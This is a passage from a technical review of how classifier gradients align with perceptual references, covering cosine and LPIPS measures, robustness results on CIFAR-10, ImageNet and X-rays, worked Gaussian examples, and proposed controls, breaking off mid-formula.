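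Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, give a theoretical reason, unrelated to perception, why a classifier's gradients would come to resemble its inputs. They call a classifier normal-aligned if, at every training point $x_i$, the gradients of all its logits are multiples of $x_i$. Such a classifier works like a matched filter, which is used in radar to detect a known signal by multiplying the received signal with a stored copy. They prove that a normal-aligned classifier achieves the lowest training loss for a given limit on the size of its gradients and offsets, provided the training data are so sparse that a classifier can adjust its loss at each point separately. Under a further condition that rules out constant classifiers, it is also as robust as possible around the training points.

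Their experiments fit this account. They measured alignment as the absolute cosine between the input and the direction to which the classifier's outputs are most sensitive. On a subset of MNIST, the cosine fell as they added more data augmentation, which fills the gaps between training images with altered copies. For robust networks on CIFAR-10, it rose with network size. In these experiments, a higher cosine seems to mean that the classifier treats its training images more like separate templates.

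Walker and colleagues also compared two kernel-based classifiers on tables of measurements. The classifier with the higher cosine (0.38 versus 0.31) was slightly more robust, with an attack success rate of 68.3% versus 71.6%. Because the data isn't visual, the higher cosine cannot reflect agreement with human vision. Alignment with the input can therefore increase with robustness even when perception plays no part.

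### The nearest point of the other class

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, objected that a good gradient should not highlight the whole image. To tell a 3 from a 5, for example, one needs only the upper part of the digit, since the lower halves look alike. They proposed the reference $\Delta x = x' - x$, where $x'$ is the closest possible image to $x$ in the other class. Adding a constant to every pixel value changes $x$ and $x'$ equally, so $\Delta x$ stays the same and avoids the problem with pixel scales. The measure also keeps the sign of the cosine similarity, so a gradient that points away from the other class lowers the classifier's score.

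This reference, too, has a geometric link to robustness. Take a point from each class and suppose that the classifier is linear around both, so that the boundary between them is flat. If both points are on the correct side, their distances to the boundary add up to the length of the line between them, measured perpendicular to the boundary:

$$\rho(x_0) + \rho(x_1) = \|x_1 - x_0\|_2 \cos(x_1 - x_0,\, g),$$

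where $\rho$ is the distance to the boundary and $g$ is the gradient that points from the class of $x_0$ towards the class of $x_1$. When the gap between the classes is the same everywhere, the average cosine is again robustness in different units.

Finding $x'$ is the hard part. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues did it by training two networks against each other. The generator receives an image and outputs a change to it. The discriminator learns to tell the two classes apart and to assign altered images to their *original* class. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies the altered image as the other class, and penalises it for the length of the change. If the training works, the generator's output is close to the smallest change that produces a believable member of the other class.

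Two synthetic problems with known answers were used to check the method. In the first, the classes are two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the shortest path from one to the other is along the radius. In the second, the images show a large or a small square with smooth noise on top, and the right change is the difference between the two squares without noise. The generated directions had average cosine similarities of 0.874 and 0.893 with the true directions, so even a perfect gradient would score only about 0.87 or 0.89 against them. For real photographs, no one knows the true direction, so the score a perfect gradient would get is also unknown.

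They then compared three ways of training a classifier: standard training, training with an added term that rewards a high cosine with $\Delta x$, and adversarial training with PGD. They used the two synthetic problems, with the true $\Delta x$, as well as the digits 3 and 5 and a set of chest X-rays with and without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The two robustness columns show how much an attack must be allowed to change each pixel value before the classifier misclassifies half of the test images. Unlike PGD, the Square Attack searches at random and needs only the classifier's outputs.

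| Data and training | Cosine with $\Delta x$ | Absolute cosine with $x$ | Robustness to PGD | Robustness to Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres, standard | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.0058 | 0.0063 |
| Spheres, trained for alignment | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.0076 | 0.0083 |
| Spheres, adversarial | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.0073 | 0.0080 |
| Squares, standard | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.170 |
| Squares, trained for alignment | 0.926 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.405 |
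| Squares, adversarial | 0.222 | 0.151 | 0.501 | 0.337 |
| Digits 3 and 5, standard | 0.171 | 0.013 | 0.198 | 0.232 |
| Digits 3 and 5, trained for alignment | 0.678 | 0.196 | 0.357 | 0.351 |
| Digits 3 and 5, adversarial | 0.345 | 0.040 | 0.547 | 0.495 |
| X-rays, standard | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| X-rays, trained for alignment | 0.163 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| X-rays, adversarial | 0.081 | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.072 |

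Both cosines rank the three training methods in the same order on all four datasets. On the spheres they have to agree, because the nearest point of the other class lies on the line through the origin and $x$. On the other datasets they could have disagreed, although three methods are few to rank. The network trained for alignment ranks first on every dataset, as expected, because its training directly rewards one of the measures.

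On three of the four datasets, the best-aligned network is not the one that best withstands PGD. On the digits, the network trained for alignment has twice the cosine of the adversarially trained one but withstands only about two thirds of the perturbation. On the squares, PGD overstates the robustness of the adversarially trained network, which the Square Attack defeats at 0.337 and PGD at 0.501. Going by the stronger attack for each network, the one trained for alignment is more robust there. That leaves only the digits and X-rays as clear cases where the best-aligned network is not the most robust. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training also helps in other ways, for example by making the classifier more nearly linear around the data.

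The theory fits the measurements well when its assumptions hold. The gap between the spheres is 0.3 everywhere, so the average distance to the boundary should be 0.15 times the cosine. When attacks were limited by total length, as the theory requires, the measured ratios of distance to cosine were between 0.148 and 0.151.

### Small cosines on photographs

Training a generator for every pair of classes would be laborious, so in a later version of the paper, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used an existing image generator that makes pictures of a requested class from a list of random numbers. For each photograph, they searched for the numbers that produce the picture of the target class closest to that photograph. This works with any number of classes, but the generator has to reproduce the background as well as the object. On a small version of the squares, the recovered directions had a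 cosine similarity of only 0.661 with the true ones.

With this method, the average cosines on CIFAR-10 were 0.008 for standard training, 0.025 for alignment training and 0.041 for adversarial training. Here the best-aligned network was also the most robust. These cosines keep their sign, so the chance level is zero and all three averages probably reflect real alignment, but even the highest corresponds to an angle of almost 88° between gradient and reference. The absolute cosines with the input were 0.008, 0.020 and 0.031, in the same order. Random directions would give 0.014, and the value for standard training is below that, as expected if the gradient is speckled and the image is smooth. The value for adversarial training is above it, but smoother gradients might explain this even if they don't match the individual photograph.

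Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also trained five networks at each of six or seven strengths of adversarial training and correlated each cosine with robustness. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.996 for the nearest point and 0.994 for the input. The gap was larger on all ten digits, with 0.897 for the nearest point and 0.185 for the input. It was also larger on the X-rays, but there the correlation was higher for the input, at 0.656 against 0.280.

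For ImageNet, they used one standard network and five robust networks published by others. The cosine with the nearest point was 0.000 for the standard network and between 0.004 and 0.009 for the robust ones, and its correlation with robustness was 0.670. The absolute cosine with the input was 0.001 for the standard network and between 0.013 and 0.016 for the robust ones, with a correlation of 0.426. This second correlation comes entirely from the difference between the standard network and the rest. Among the five robust networks, the correlation calculated from the published values is about −0.9, and the two most robust networks have the lowest cosines with the input. Five networks of different designs are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that a measure can separate robust from standard classifiers without ranking the robust ones correctly.

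### Training towards a reference

Ganz and colleagues used the cosine to train classifiers instead of to measure them. They added a term to the usual loss that pulls the logit gradient of every class $k$ towards a reference $r_k(x)$:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{k} \big[1 - \cos(\nabla f_k(x),\, r_k(x))\big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Training used no adversarial examples. They tried four references, three of which point from the current image towards a representative of the target class:

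- one arbitrary training image of the class, the same for every $x$;
- the average of all training images of the class;
- the image of the class with the smallest pixel distance to $x$, out of a limited set.

The fourth reference direction is the score of the class minus the score of the data. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals the gradient of an ideal classifier's log-probability, $\nabla_x \log p(k \mid x)$. A denoiser that works with or without a class label can estimate both scores.

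The table gives the accuracy of a small ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 under attacks of length up to 0.5. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, under attack | Transformer, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.87% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 15.47% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 13.73% |
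| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 13.91% |
| Score difference | 78.56% | 55.39% | 61.02% |
| Adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% | 42.99% |

All four references made the ResNet far more robust than standard training did, and with the transformer, the score-difference reference even beat adversarial training. These results are strong evidence of robustness but weaker evidence that the cosine measures perceptual alignment, because Ganz and colleagues judged the trained networks' alignment only by eye. When they increased the weight $\lambda$, the networks became more robust and the altered images looked more like the target classes, but they again judged the images by eye, so we can't tell which cosine corresponds to which visual impression.

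A classifier can have a perfect cosine with the one-image or class-mean reference and still be crude. Let the logit of class $k$ be $f_k(x) = -\tfrac12\|x - m_k\|_2^2$, where $m_k$ is the representative of the class. Its gradient is $m_k - x$, so its cosine with the reference is 1 for every image and every class. But this classifier picks the class whose representative is closest in pixel distance, which is a poor way to recognise photographs. The part $-x$ is also common to all classes and drops out of the probabilities. The prediction depends only on the differences between logits, and the gradient of each difference, $m_i - m_j$, is the same for every photograph. Since a perfect cosine with these references does not ensure accuracy, the network that Ganz and colleagues trained must get its accuracy from the other part of the loss.

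Denoisers work on noisy images and the classifier works on clean ones, so Ganz and colleagues had to choose a noise level for the score difference. If there is too much noise, the reference has little to do with the particular photograph, and if there is too little, the two scores are nearly identical and their difference is meaningless. They chose a medium level and assumed that the class probabilities there are about the same as for the clean image.

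That assumption suits some classifiers better than others. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) compares a classifier's gradients at successive noise levels, dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the image. The ratio was low for a robust classifier, but a standard classifier's gradients were unstable. Comparing a clean gradient with a noisy reference therefore puts the standard classifier at a disadvantage, and part of any difference in cosine similarity may reflect stability under noise.

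### References without a target class

The four references of Ganz and colleagues all contain some information about the target class. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tests one that contains none, the edges of the photograph itself. Training the correct class's logit gradient to match these edges gave about 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training, even though the edges of a dog don't show how to turn it into a cat. Some of the benefit in the other experiments may therefore come from making the gradient look like an image, with clean lines and little speckle, regardless of its direction. Training loss gradients the same way did not work well, so the result may also depend on which gradient is trained.

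Another trained network can also supply the reference. Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, trained a student network so that its gradient map for the correct class matched that of a teacher network, and later restricted the match to the teacher's most important pixels. The student reached 90.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.25% and 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training. This seems to work as a training method, but similarity to a teacher's gradient is evidence of perceptual alignment only if someone has already shown that the teacher's gradient is aligned.

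### A worked example with two Gaussian classes

For two simple classes, we can compute the best possible classifier and its score against each reference. In this example, an "image" consists of two numbers. Images of class A come from a normal distribution centred on $m = (1,0)$, and images of class B from one centred on $-m = (-1,0)$. Both distributions have variance 1 in every direction, and the classes are equally common. Only the first number depends on the class, and the second represents the background.

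The optimal classifier assigns class A the probability

$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\langle m, x\rangle}} .$$

The gradient of $\log p(A \mid x)$ is $2\,p(B \mid x)\, m$, which always points along $(1,0)$. Moving an image towards class A along this gradient raises its first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. At $x = (-1,2)$, the class probabilities are $p(A \mid x) = 0.12$ and $p(B \mid x) = 0.88$. The score of class A is $m - x = (2,-2)$, and the score of class B is $(0,-2)$. The score of the data is the average of these two, weighted by the class probabilities: $0.12\,(2,-2) + 0.88\,(0,-2) = (0.24,-2)$.

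| Reference | Vector | Cosine with the optimal gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | $(-1,\,2)$ | −0.45, or 0.45 as an absolute value |
| Mean of class A minus $x$ | $(2,\,-2)$ | 0.71 |
| Score of class A | $(2,\,-2)$ | 0.71 |
| Score of the data | $(0.24,\,-2)$ | 0.12 |
| Score of class A minus score of the data | $(1.76,\,0)$ | 1.00 |

The same gradient, from an optimal classifier, thus scores anywhere from 0.12 to 1.00 depending on the reference direction. The table omits the nearest point of the other class because the two distributions overlap everywhere. An image of class A can occur at $x$ itself, so the shortest change has length zero and no direction. A similar problem may arise with the X-rays, where the severity of the disease varies continuously.

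A more unusual background lowers most of the scores further. At $x = (-1,20)$, the absolute cosine with the input falls to 0.05 and the cosine with the mean of class A minus $x$ falls to 0.10, although nothing relevant to the class has changed. Having many background values lowers the cosine in the same way as having one extreme value. Suppose each image has 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, and only the first one depends on the class. For a typical image of class B, the difference from the mean of class A then has a length of about $\sqrt{4 + 3{,}072} \approx 55$, but its component along the optimal gradient is only 2, so the cosine is about 0.04. Photographs are not independent noise, so this example does not explain the similar value that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but it shows that a cosine this small is not evidence of a bad gradient.

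In any such example, the score difference has a cosine of 1.00 with the optimal classifier's gradient, because Bayes' rule makes the two equal. No other reference in the table has this guarantee. But it holds for the gradient of the log probability, and Ganz and colleagues applied the reference to logits. Because of the ambiguity in logits that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, an optimal classifier could still have a low cosine when measured on logits. With real images, both scores are also estimates from a trained network.

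### Countless meaningful directions

Suppose two robust classifiers receive the same photograph of a dog. Following one classifier's gradient would turn the dog into a cat by changing its ears and muzzle, and following the other's would do so by changing its fur and eyes. Both results look like cats, but if the changes do not overlap, the two gradients have a cosine of 0 with each other, so at least one must have a low cosine with any single reference. The objection of Ganz and colleagues, that no single gradient is the correct one, therefore applies to every measure in this section.

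Instead of a single reference, one could collect $k$ perpendicular directions that people accept and compute the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the space they span. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest a step toward this, a training penalty that takes account of several nearest points. Using more directions raises the chance level, because a random direction in $d$ dimensions has on average $k/d$ of its squared length in that space. On CIFAR-10 this is 4% for 128 directions, compared with 0.03% for one. A more basic problem is that a space containing the direction from dog to cat also contains the opposite direction, so the measure gives the same value for both.

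Another answer is that the gradient is the direction in which the output rises fastest for a change of a given length, and for a given distribution of images there is exactly one such direction for $\log p(k \mid x)$. Changing the ears and changing the fur may both be acceptable ways to get to a cat, but the true probabilities determine how much each should contribute. This is a good defence of the score difference, but the measure then shows how close a classifier comes to the optimal one, and it relates to human perception only if people would find the optimal gradient meaningful. The two Gaussian classes give some reason to doubt that they would. The optimal gradient at $(-1,2)$ leads to images that keep their unusual background, while the direction towards the mean leads to a typical member of class A, and a person might reasonably prefer either. The direction of steepest ascent also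 depends on how one measures the length of a change, so the same classifier has a different one in a different colour space.

Even if one accepts the objection, a cosine well above a fair baseline is good evidence that a gradient resembles the reference, and if the reference is meaningful to people, the gradient is at least partly meaningful too. A low cosine is weak evidence of anything, because the gradient may follow another direction that people would accept just as readily. On this reading, the robust network's cosine of 0.041 on CIFAR-10 shows that part of its gradient points towards the other class, while the remaining 99.8% of the squared length could be noise or other meaningful changes.

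The cosine treats every pixel value alike, so it cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. Moving every whisker in a reference by one pixel could bring its cosine with the original close to zero, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Tolerating such differences requires a measure of visual similarity, such as LPIPS, in place of the cosine.

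## LPIPS similarity between the gradient and the score of the data

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images through the activations of a trained network instead of pixel by pixel, so small shifts should affect it less than they affect the cosine. Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to compare classifiers' gradients with the score of the data, and found the highest similarity at a moderate level of robustness. The pattern is consistent, but it may have less to do with perception than it seems, because both the score as a reference and LPIPS as a distance have problems.

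### How LPIPS turns activations into a distance

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on top of ordinary image classifiers, most often AlexNet. To compare two images, one runs both through the network and keeps the activations of its five convolutional layers. Each layer has a grid of locations, with a list of numbers at each location, one per channel. A channel is the response of one learned pattern detector. One rescales every list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for its channel, and adds up the squares. Averaging over the $N_l$ locations $p$ of each layer $l$ and adding up the layers gives the distance:

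$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat a^l_p(x) - \hat a^l_p(x_0)\big)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat a$ stands for the rescaled activations, $w_l$ for the weights and $\odot$ for multiplication channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one location the first image has activations $(3,4)$ and the second $(4,3)$. Rescaling to unit length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, which differ by 0.2 in each channel. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the location contributes $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$. If the second image had activations $(6,8)$ instead, the contribution would be zero, because rescaling removes differences in overall strength.

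The channel weights are learned from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues cut patches of 64 × 64 pixels from photographs and distorted each patch in two ways, for example with blur, noise, shifts, colour changes or compression. People recruited online saw the original and both distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. The training set has about 151,000 such triplets, with two judgments on each. A small extra network receives the distances from the original to each distorted version and predicts the choice. Training adjusts the channel weights to improve this prediction, while AlexNet stays fixed. There are 1,152 channel weights, none of which may be negative, and about half of them end up at zero.

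On BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues' collection of human judgments, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people 69.8% of the time, averaged over six test sets. Plain pixel distance agreed with people 63.2% of the time, and one person agreed with others 73.9% of the time. AlexNet reached 68.9% without any fitting, so most of the agreement comes from the classifier's own features. The team chose small patches partly to focus people on low-level similarity rather than on what the picture shows. LPIPS therefore measures whether two images have similar local structure, which is a weaker property than looking like the same object.

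### Similarity peaks at moderate robustness

At each photograph $x$, Srinivas and colleagues computed the classifier's logit gradient and estimated the score as $(D(x,\sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$, where $D$ is the denoiser of a published image generator. They used a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 pixels. They chose the levels at which the score looked best by eye before running any LPIPS comparison, so they could not tune the noise level to the result. They reported $1 - \text{LPIPS}$, so higher values mean greater similarity.

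On CIFAR-10, they trained networks of one architecture, ResNet-18, with several methods, each at many strengths:

- a penalty on the squared length of the gradient;
- a penalty on how much the output changes when noise is added to the image;
- training on noisy images, as in randomized smoothing;
- adversarial training with PGD.

They repeated the training with ten random seeds and plotted the average, lowest and highest values. They also adversarially trained networks on 64-pixel ImageNet photographs and tested published robust networks on full-size ones.

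On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose gradually as training put more weight on robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength, and then fell. Accuracy dropped steeply among the most robust networks. The curves had the same shape for the different training methods, so the peak is not specific to PGD. For the 64-pixel ImageNet networks, both similarity and accuracy also rose and then fell. For the published ImageNet networks, the similarity only rose, perhaps because none of them was robust enough to reach the decline.

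Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but have noisy gradients. "Bayes-aligned" networks, named after the Bayes-optimal (best possible) classifier, are accurate and have gradients that resemble the score. Excessively robust networks have lost both accuracy and alignment. The experiment supports this description of the curve, but it does not test whether the networks at the peak have gradients close to those of an optimal classifier.

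### The optimal gradient leaves out what the classes share

Srinivas and colleagues would have preferred to compare a model's gradient with the optimal classifier's gradient. Since nobody has that classifier, they used the score "as a proxy", arguing that both vectors lie along the same data manifold. They list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one, because two vectors in the same tangent space can point in very different directions. In 128 dimensions, the number they used to estimate the CIFAR-10 manifold, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.07.

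By Bayes' rule, anything the classes share, such as the background, cancels out of an optimal classifier's gradient but remains in the score. That gradient therefore cannot, in general, fully match the score, and the gradient of a worse classifier that also responds to the background might match it better.

This would matter for a dataset that Srinivas and colleagues used for another test in the same paper. Each image shows a handwritten digit with the letter "A" above or below it, and the letter is unrelated to the digit. The score of these images would include changes that make the letter more typical. An optimal digit classifier would ignore the letter, so its gradient map would be empty there, and LPIPS would count that as a difference from the score. Counting it as a difference conflicts with the hypothesis of Srinivas and colleagues that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when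 they highlight only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes.

Photographs that the classifier finds easy bring out another difference. Rearranging the formula for the optimal gradient gives

$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \big(1-p_i\big)\Big[s_i - \sum_{j\neq i} \tfrac{p_j}{1-p_i}\,s_j\Big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ at $x$ and $s_j$ is the score of that class. The bracket compares class $i$ with its closest rivals. For a clear photograph of a cat, the optimal gradient is short and points towards whatever separates cats from, say, dogs and foxes. The score of the cat class points towards a more typical photograph of a cat, including its fur, its cushion and the lighting. Subtracting the unconditional score from the class score, as Ganz and colleagues did for their training reference, would remove the mismatch in principle.

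### Equal and weighted sums of logit gradients

For CIFAR-10, the main comparison used a denoiser that knows nothing about classes, so the reference was the score of all images together. To match it, Srinivas and colleagues added up the logit gradients of all ten classes with equal weight:

$$g_{\text{equal}} = \sum_k \nabla f_k(x).$$

The energy-based reading of a classifier, which Chang Ortega and colleagues use to train their joint models, weights each class by its probability instead:

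$$g_{\text{weighted}} = \nabla \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)} = \sum_k p_k\, \nabla f_k(x).$$

For a confident classifier, the weighted sum is almost the same as the predicted class's logit gradient, while the equal sum gives the other nine classes the same weight as the predicted one. The two sums can point in opposite directions. This happens, for example, with two classes of two-number "images" that are normally distributed with variance 1 around $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, when the logits are the exact log densities. At $x = (-1,0)$, the class scores are $(3,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the class probabilities are 0.018 and 0.982. The weighted sum is $(-0.93, 0)$, which is the true score of the data and points towards the centre of the nearer class. The equal sum is $(2,0)$, which points into the gap between the classes, where images are less probable.

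The equal sum is also an extreme case of the ambiguity in logits that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out. Subtracting the average logit from every logit makes $g_{\text{equal}}$ zero everywhere without changing any prediction. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* suggests that adversarial training protects gradients from such arbitrary changes, because the attack used in training depends on the gradient. This holds for the loss gradient, which the attack follows, but not for the logit gradients.

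Training does not determine the equal sum either. The last layer computes each logit from the final features $h(x)$ as $f_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$, so the equal sum is the gradient of $(\sum_k w_k)^\top h$. If the training loss depends only on the class probabilities, its derivatives with respect to the vectors $w_k$ add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, $\sum_k w_k$ then keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay. So the equal sum is roughly the gradient of a random mixture of learned features.

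Srinivas and colleagues also ran the CIFAR-10 comparison with the predicted class's logit gradient and a denoiser that takes a class label, and saw no qualitative difference. This makes the curve more credible, since it does not depend on the odd formula, but also harder to interpret. If a nearly random mixture of features gives the same pattern as the logit of the predicted class, LPIPS may be measuring something that all gradients of a robust network share, such as smoothness, rather than information about the class.

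### LPIPS outside the photographs it was fitted to

In BAPPS, people compared two distorted versions of a photograph with the original. Gradient and score maps aren't distorted versions of anything and don't look much like photographs, so the 69.8% agreement doesn't show how well LPIPS would predict people's judgments of them.

LPIPS is difficult to apply to gradients because it depends on the contrast of the maps. In *lpips 0.1.4*, the notes to the standard software, Zhang (2021) tells users to supply colour images with values between −1 and 1. A gradient has no natural range, so researchers have to choose a scale, and Srinivas and colleagues do not describe theirs. Two uniform grey images have an LPIPS of zero, so scaling down any two maps far enough makes them almost identical. If a map has a few extreme pixels, dividing by the largest value leaves the rest nearly grey, while capping those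 pixels first gives a map with full contrast. Cosine similarity does not depend on the scale of either map.

LPIPS may be fairly tolerant of moderate changes in contrast. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) compared several metrics on corrupted photographs and judged LPIPS not sensitive enough to global contrast changes such as fog. It suggests that classifier features cause this, since a classifier should recognise an object in any light. This tolerance would make the choice of scale less important, but it is also a fault in a measure of human perception.

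Image size also affects LPIPS distances. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that applying LPIPS directly to 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images biases the distances through effects at the image border, so it enlarges the images to 224 pixels first. A 32-pixel gradient map also needs enlarging, but this turns its speckle into small squares or soft blobs, depending on the method. For full-size ImageNet photographs, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the score from copies shrunk to 64 pixels. The gradient and the score then have different resolutions, and resizing one to match the other makes it smoother.

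LPIPS has only limited tolerance for small shifts, even though this tolerance is the main reason to prefer it to the cosine. According to *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), shifts too small for people to notice can reverse the order in which LPIPS ranks two images. A redesigned network that blurs its activations before reducing their resolution cut these reversals by more than 80% and matched human judgments slightly better.

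### Smoothness could explain the rise and the fall

A standard classifier's gradient is mostly fine speckle, and more robust classifiers have smoother gradients. The score map's smoothness is somewhere in between. If LPIPS responded mainly to smoothness, the similarity would rise as the gradients became closer to the score in smoothness, then fall as they became smoother than the score. The similarity followed this pattern in the experiment.

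The noise level largely determines how smooth the score map is. Suppose some pattern varies in strength across photographs with standard deviation $s$, following a normal distribution around zero. The best denoiser multiplies the pattern's strength by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, so in the score a pattern of typical strength has size

$$\frac{s}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 0.20 for a faint pattern ($s = 0.05$), 1.00 for a medium one ($s = 0.5$) and 0.20 for a strong one ($s = 5$). The score therefore consists mostly of patterns whose typical strength is close to the noise level. In photographs, broad patterns tend to be strong and fine ones faint, so a higher noise level gives a coarser map. Real denoisers are more sophisticated than this, but if smoothness explains the peak, repeating the experiment with a larger $\sigma$ should move the peak towards more robust networks. The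 ten random seeds do not test this, because they vary only the training of the classifiers.

Some evidence suggests that deep features are sensitive to smoothness. Zhang and colleagues compared features from an image-generating network with SSIM, an older similarity formula, on patches where the two disagreed. The network's features registered blur as a larger change than SSIM did, and correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together, as a smaller one. Neighbouring pixels are more correlated in a robust classifier's gradient than in a standard one's, so the robust classifier's gradient might score better even if its pattern were unrelated to the photograph. LPIPS is also not especially accurate on blur. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) found that AlexNet features without fitted weights matched people's ratings of blurred images slightly better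 than LPIPS did.

Smoothing has confounded earlier comparisons between models and human vision. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite recent work in which blurring an ordinary classifier's inputs reproduced part of generative models' apparent advantage in matching people. None of these studies measured gradient maps, so smoothness is still untested as an explanation for results on them.

### Perceptual metrics from robust networks

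LPIPS relies on a standard classifier, which small perturbations can fool. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel value in ImageNet photographs by at most 0.05, so that the classifier's activations differed as much as possible from those for the originals. For nearly all the photographs, the LPIPS distance between the two versions exceeded 0.5, a level that earlier work associated with visible differences. This weakness is a particular concern for gradient maps because a standard classifier's gradient is itself an adversarial direction, and such directions often transfer between networks. LPIPS could therefore be sensitive to patterns in these maps that mean nothing to people.

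R-LPIPS tries to make LPIPS robust to attack by fitting the channel weights on adversarially perturbed patches, but it leaves AlexNet itself unchanged. On one type of distorted patch, this raised agreement with human judgments under attack only from 70.0% to 75.2%. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that under a stronger attack on the reference image, R-LPIPS picked the version people preferred in only 7.0% of BAPPS cases.

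Croce and colleagues made the network itself robust. They started from CLIP models and from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled pictures. Their main method trains the network to keep its output for a perturbed image close to the original network's output for the clean image. The distance between two images depends on the angle between the network's outputs for them. They used BAPPS and NIGHTS, the latter a collection of human judgments about larger synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour and the number of objects. The table shows how often each metric, without training on such judgments, agreed with people on unperturbed images.

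| Network | NIGHTS, standard | NIGHTS, robust | BAPPS, standard | BAPPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 71.5% | 74.4% |

Robust training improved agreement in every case, although it usually lowers accuracy on other tasks. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS removed most of the difference on that dataset, but the robust versions still agreed better on BAPPS. A better classifier is not necessarily a better perceptual metric. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) makes the same point and cites work in which the two were negatively correlated.

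These results make a robust network look like the natural replacement for AlexNet, but using one to judge robust gradients would be partly circular. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* illustrates the problem. It measures small changes to an image with the matrix

$$G(x) = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\, J_k(x)^\top J_k(x),$$

where $J_k$ is the derivative of layer $k$ of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and $N_k$ is the number of activations in that layer. This is the sensitivity matrix of Berardino and colleagues, summed over layers. The paper justifies the choice of a robust network partly by citing the literature on perceptually aligned gradients, including Srinivas and colleagues. Using this distance to test whether robust gradients are aligned would assume what the test is meant to establish.

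The same paper shows how much the choice of network can matter. Its method changes a photograph into another class, such as a cat into a dog, while keeping the change small according to $G$. It scored the results with networks that were not used to make them. On animal photographs, the distance between the new images and the originals was 0.53 with a standard network, against 0.65 for the best competing method. With a robust network, the distances were 0.31 and 1.75. The paper concludes that the robust distance reveals faults that standard distances miss. That may be true, but a robust network would also favour images optimised with another robust network if the two shared the same biases. Scoring with a separate network rules out overfitting to one network's weights, but not a bias common to all robust networks.

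Replacing AlexNet with a robust network in Srinivas and colleagues' comparison raises the same concern. Feather and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks respond more to smooth patches and shading, while standard networks respond more to unstructured noise. A robust metric might therefore barely distinguish a standard classifier's gradient map from uniform grey, whether or not people would see more in it. If standard and robust metrics ranked the classifiers in the same order, the ranking would at least not depend on which metric was used.

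### Controls for the comparison

One could test the smoothness explanation directly by generating blurred noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies, from broad patches to fine speckle, as each classifier's gradient. The noise would be as smooth as the gradient but unrelated to the photograph. If its similarity to the score also rose and fell with the classifier's robustness, the published curve would be little evidence of what the gradients depict.

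Gradients from other photographs make a stricter control, because they are real gradients with realistic edges and textures. Write $\mathrm{sim}$ for $1-\text{LPIPS}$, $g$ for the gradient, $s$ for the score and $x'$ for a different photograph. The quantity to plot against robustness is then

$$\Delta = \mathrm{sim}\big(g(x), s(x)\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(g(x'), s(x)\big),$$

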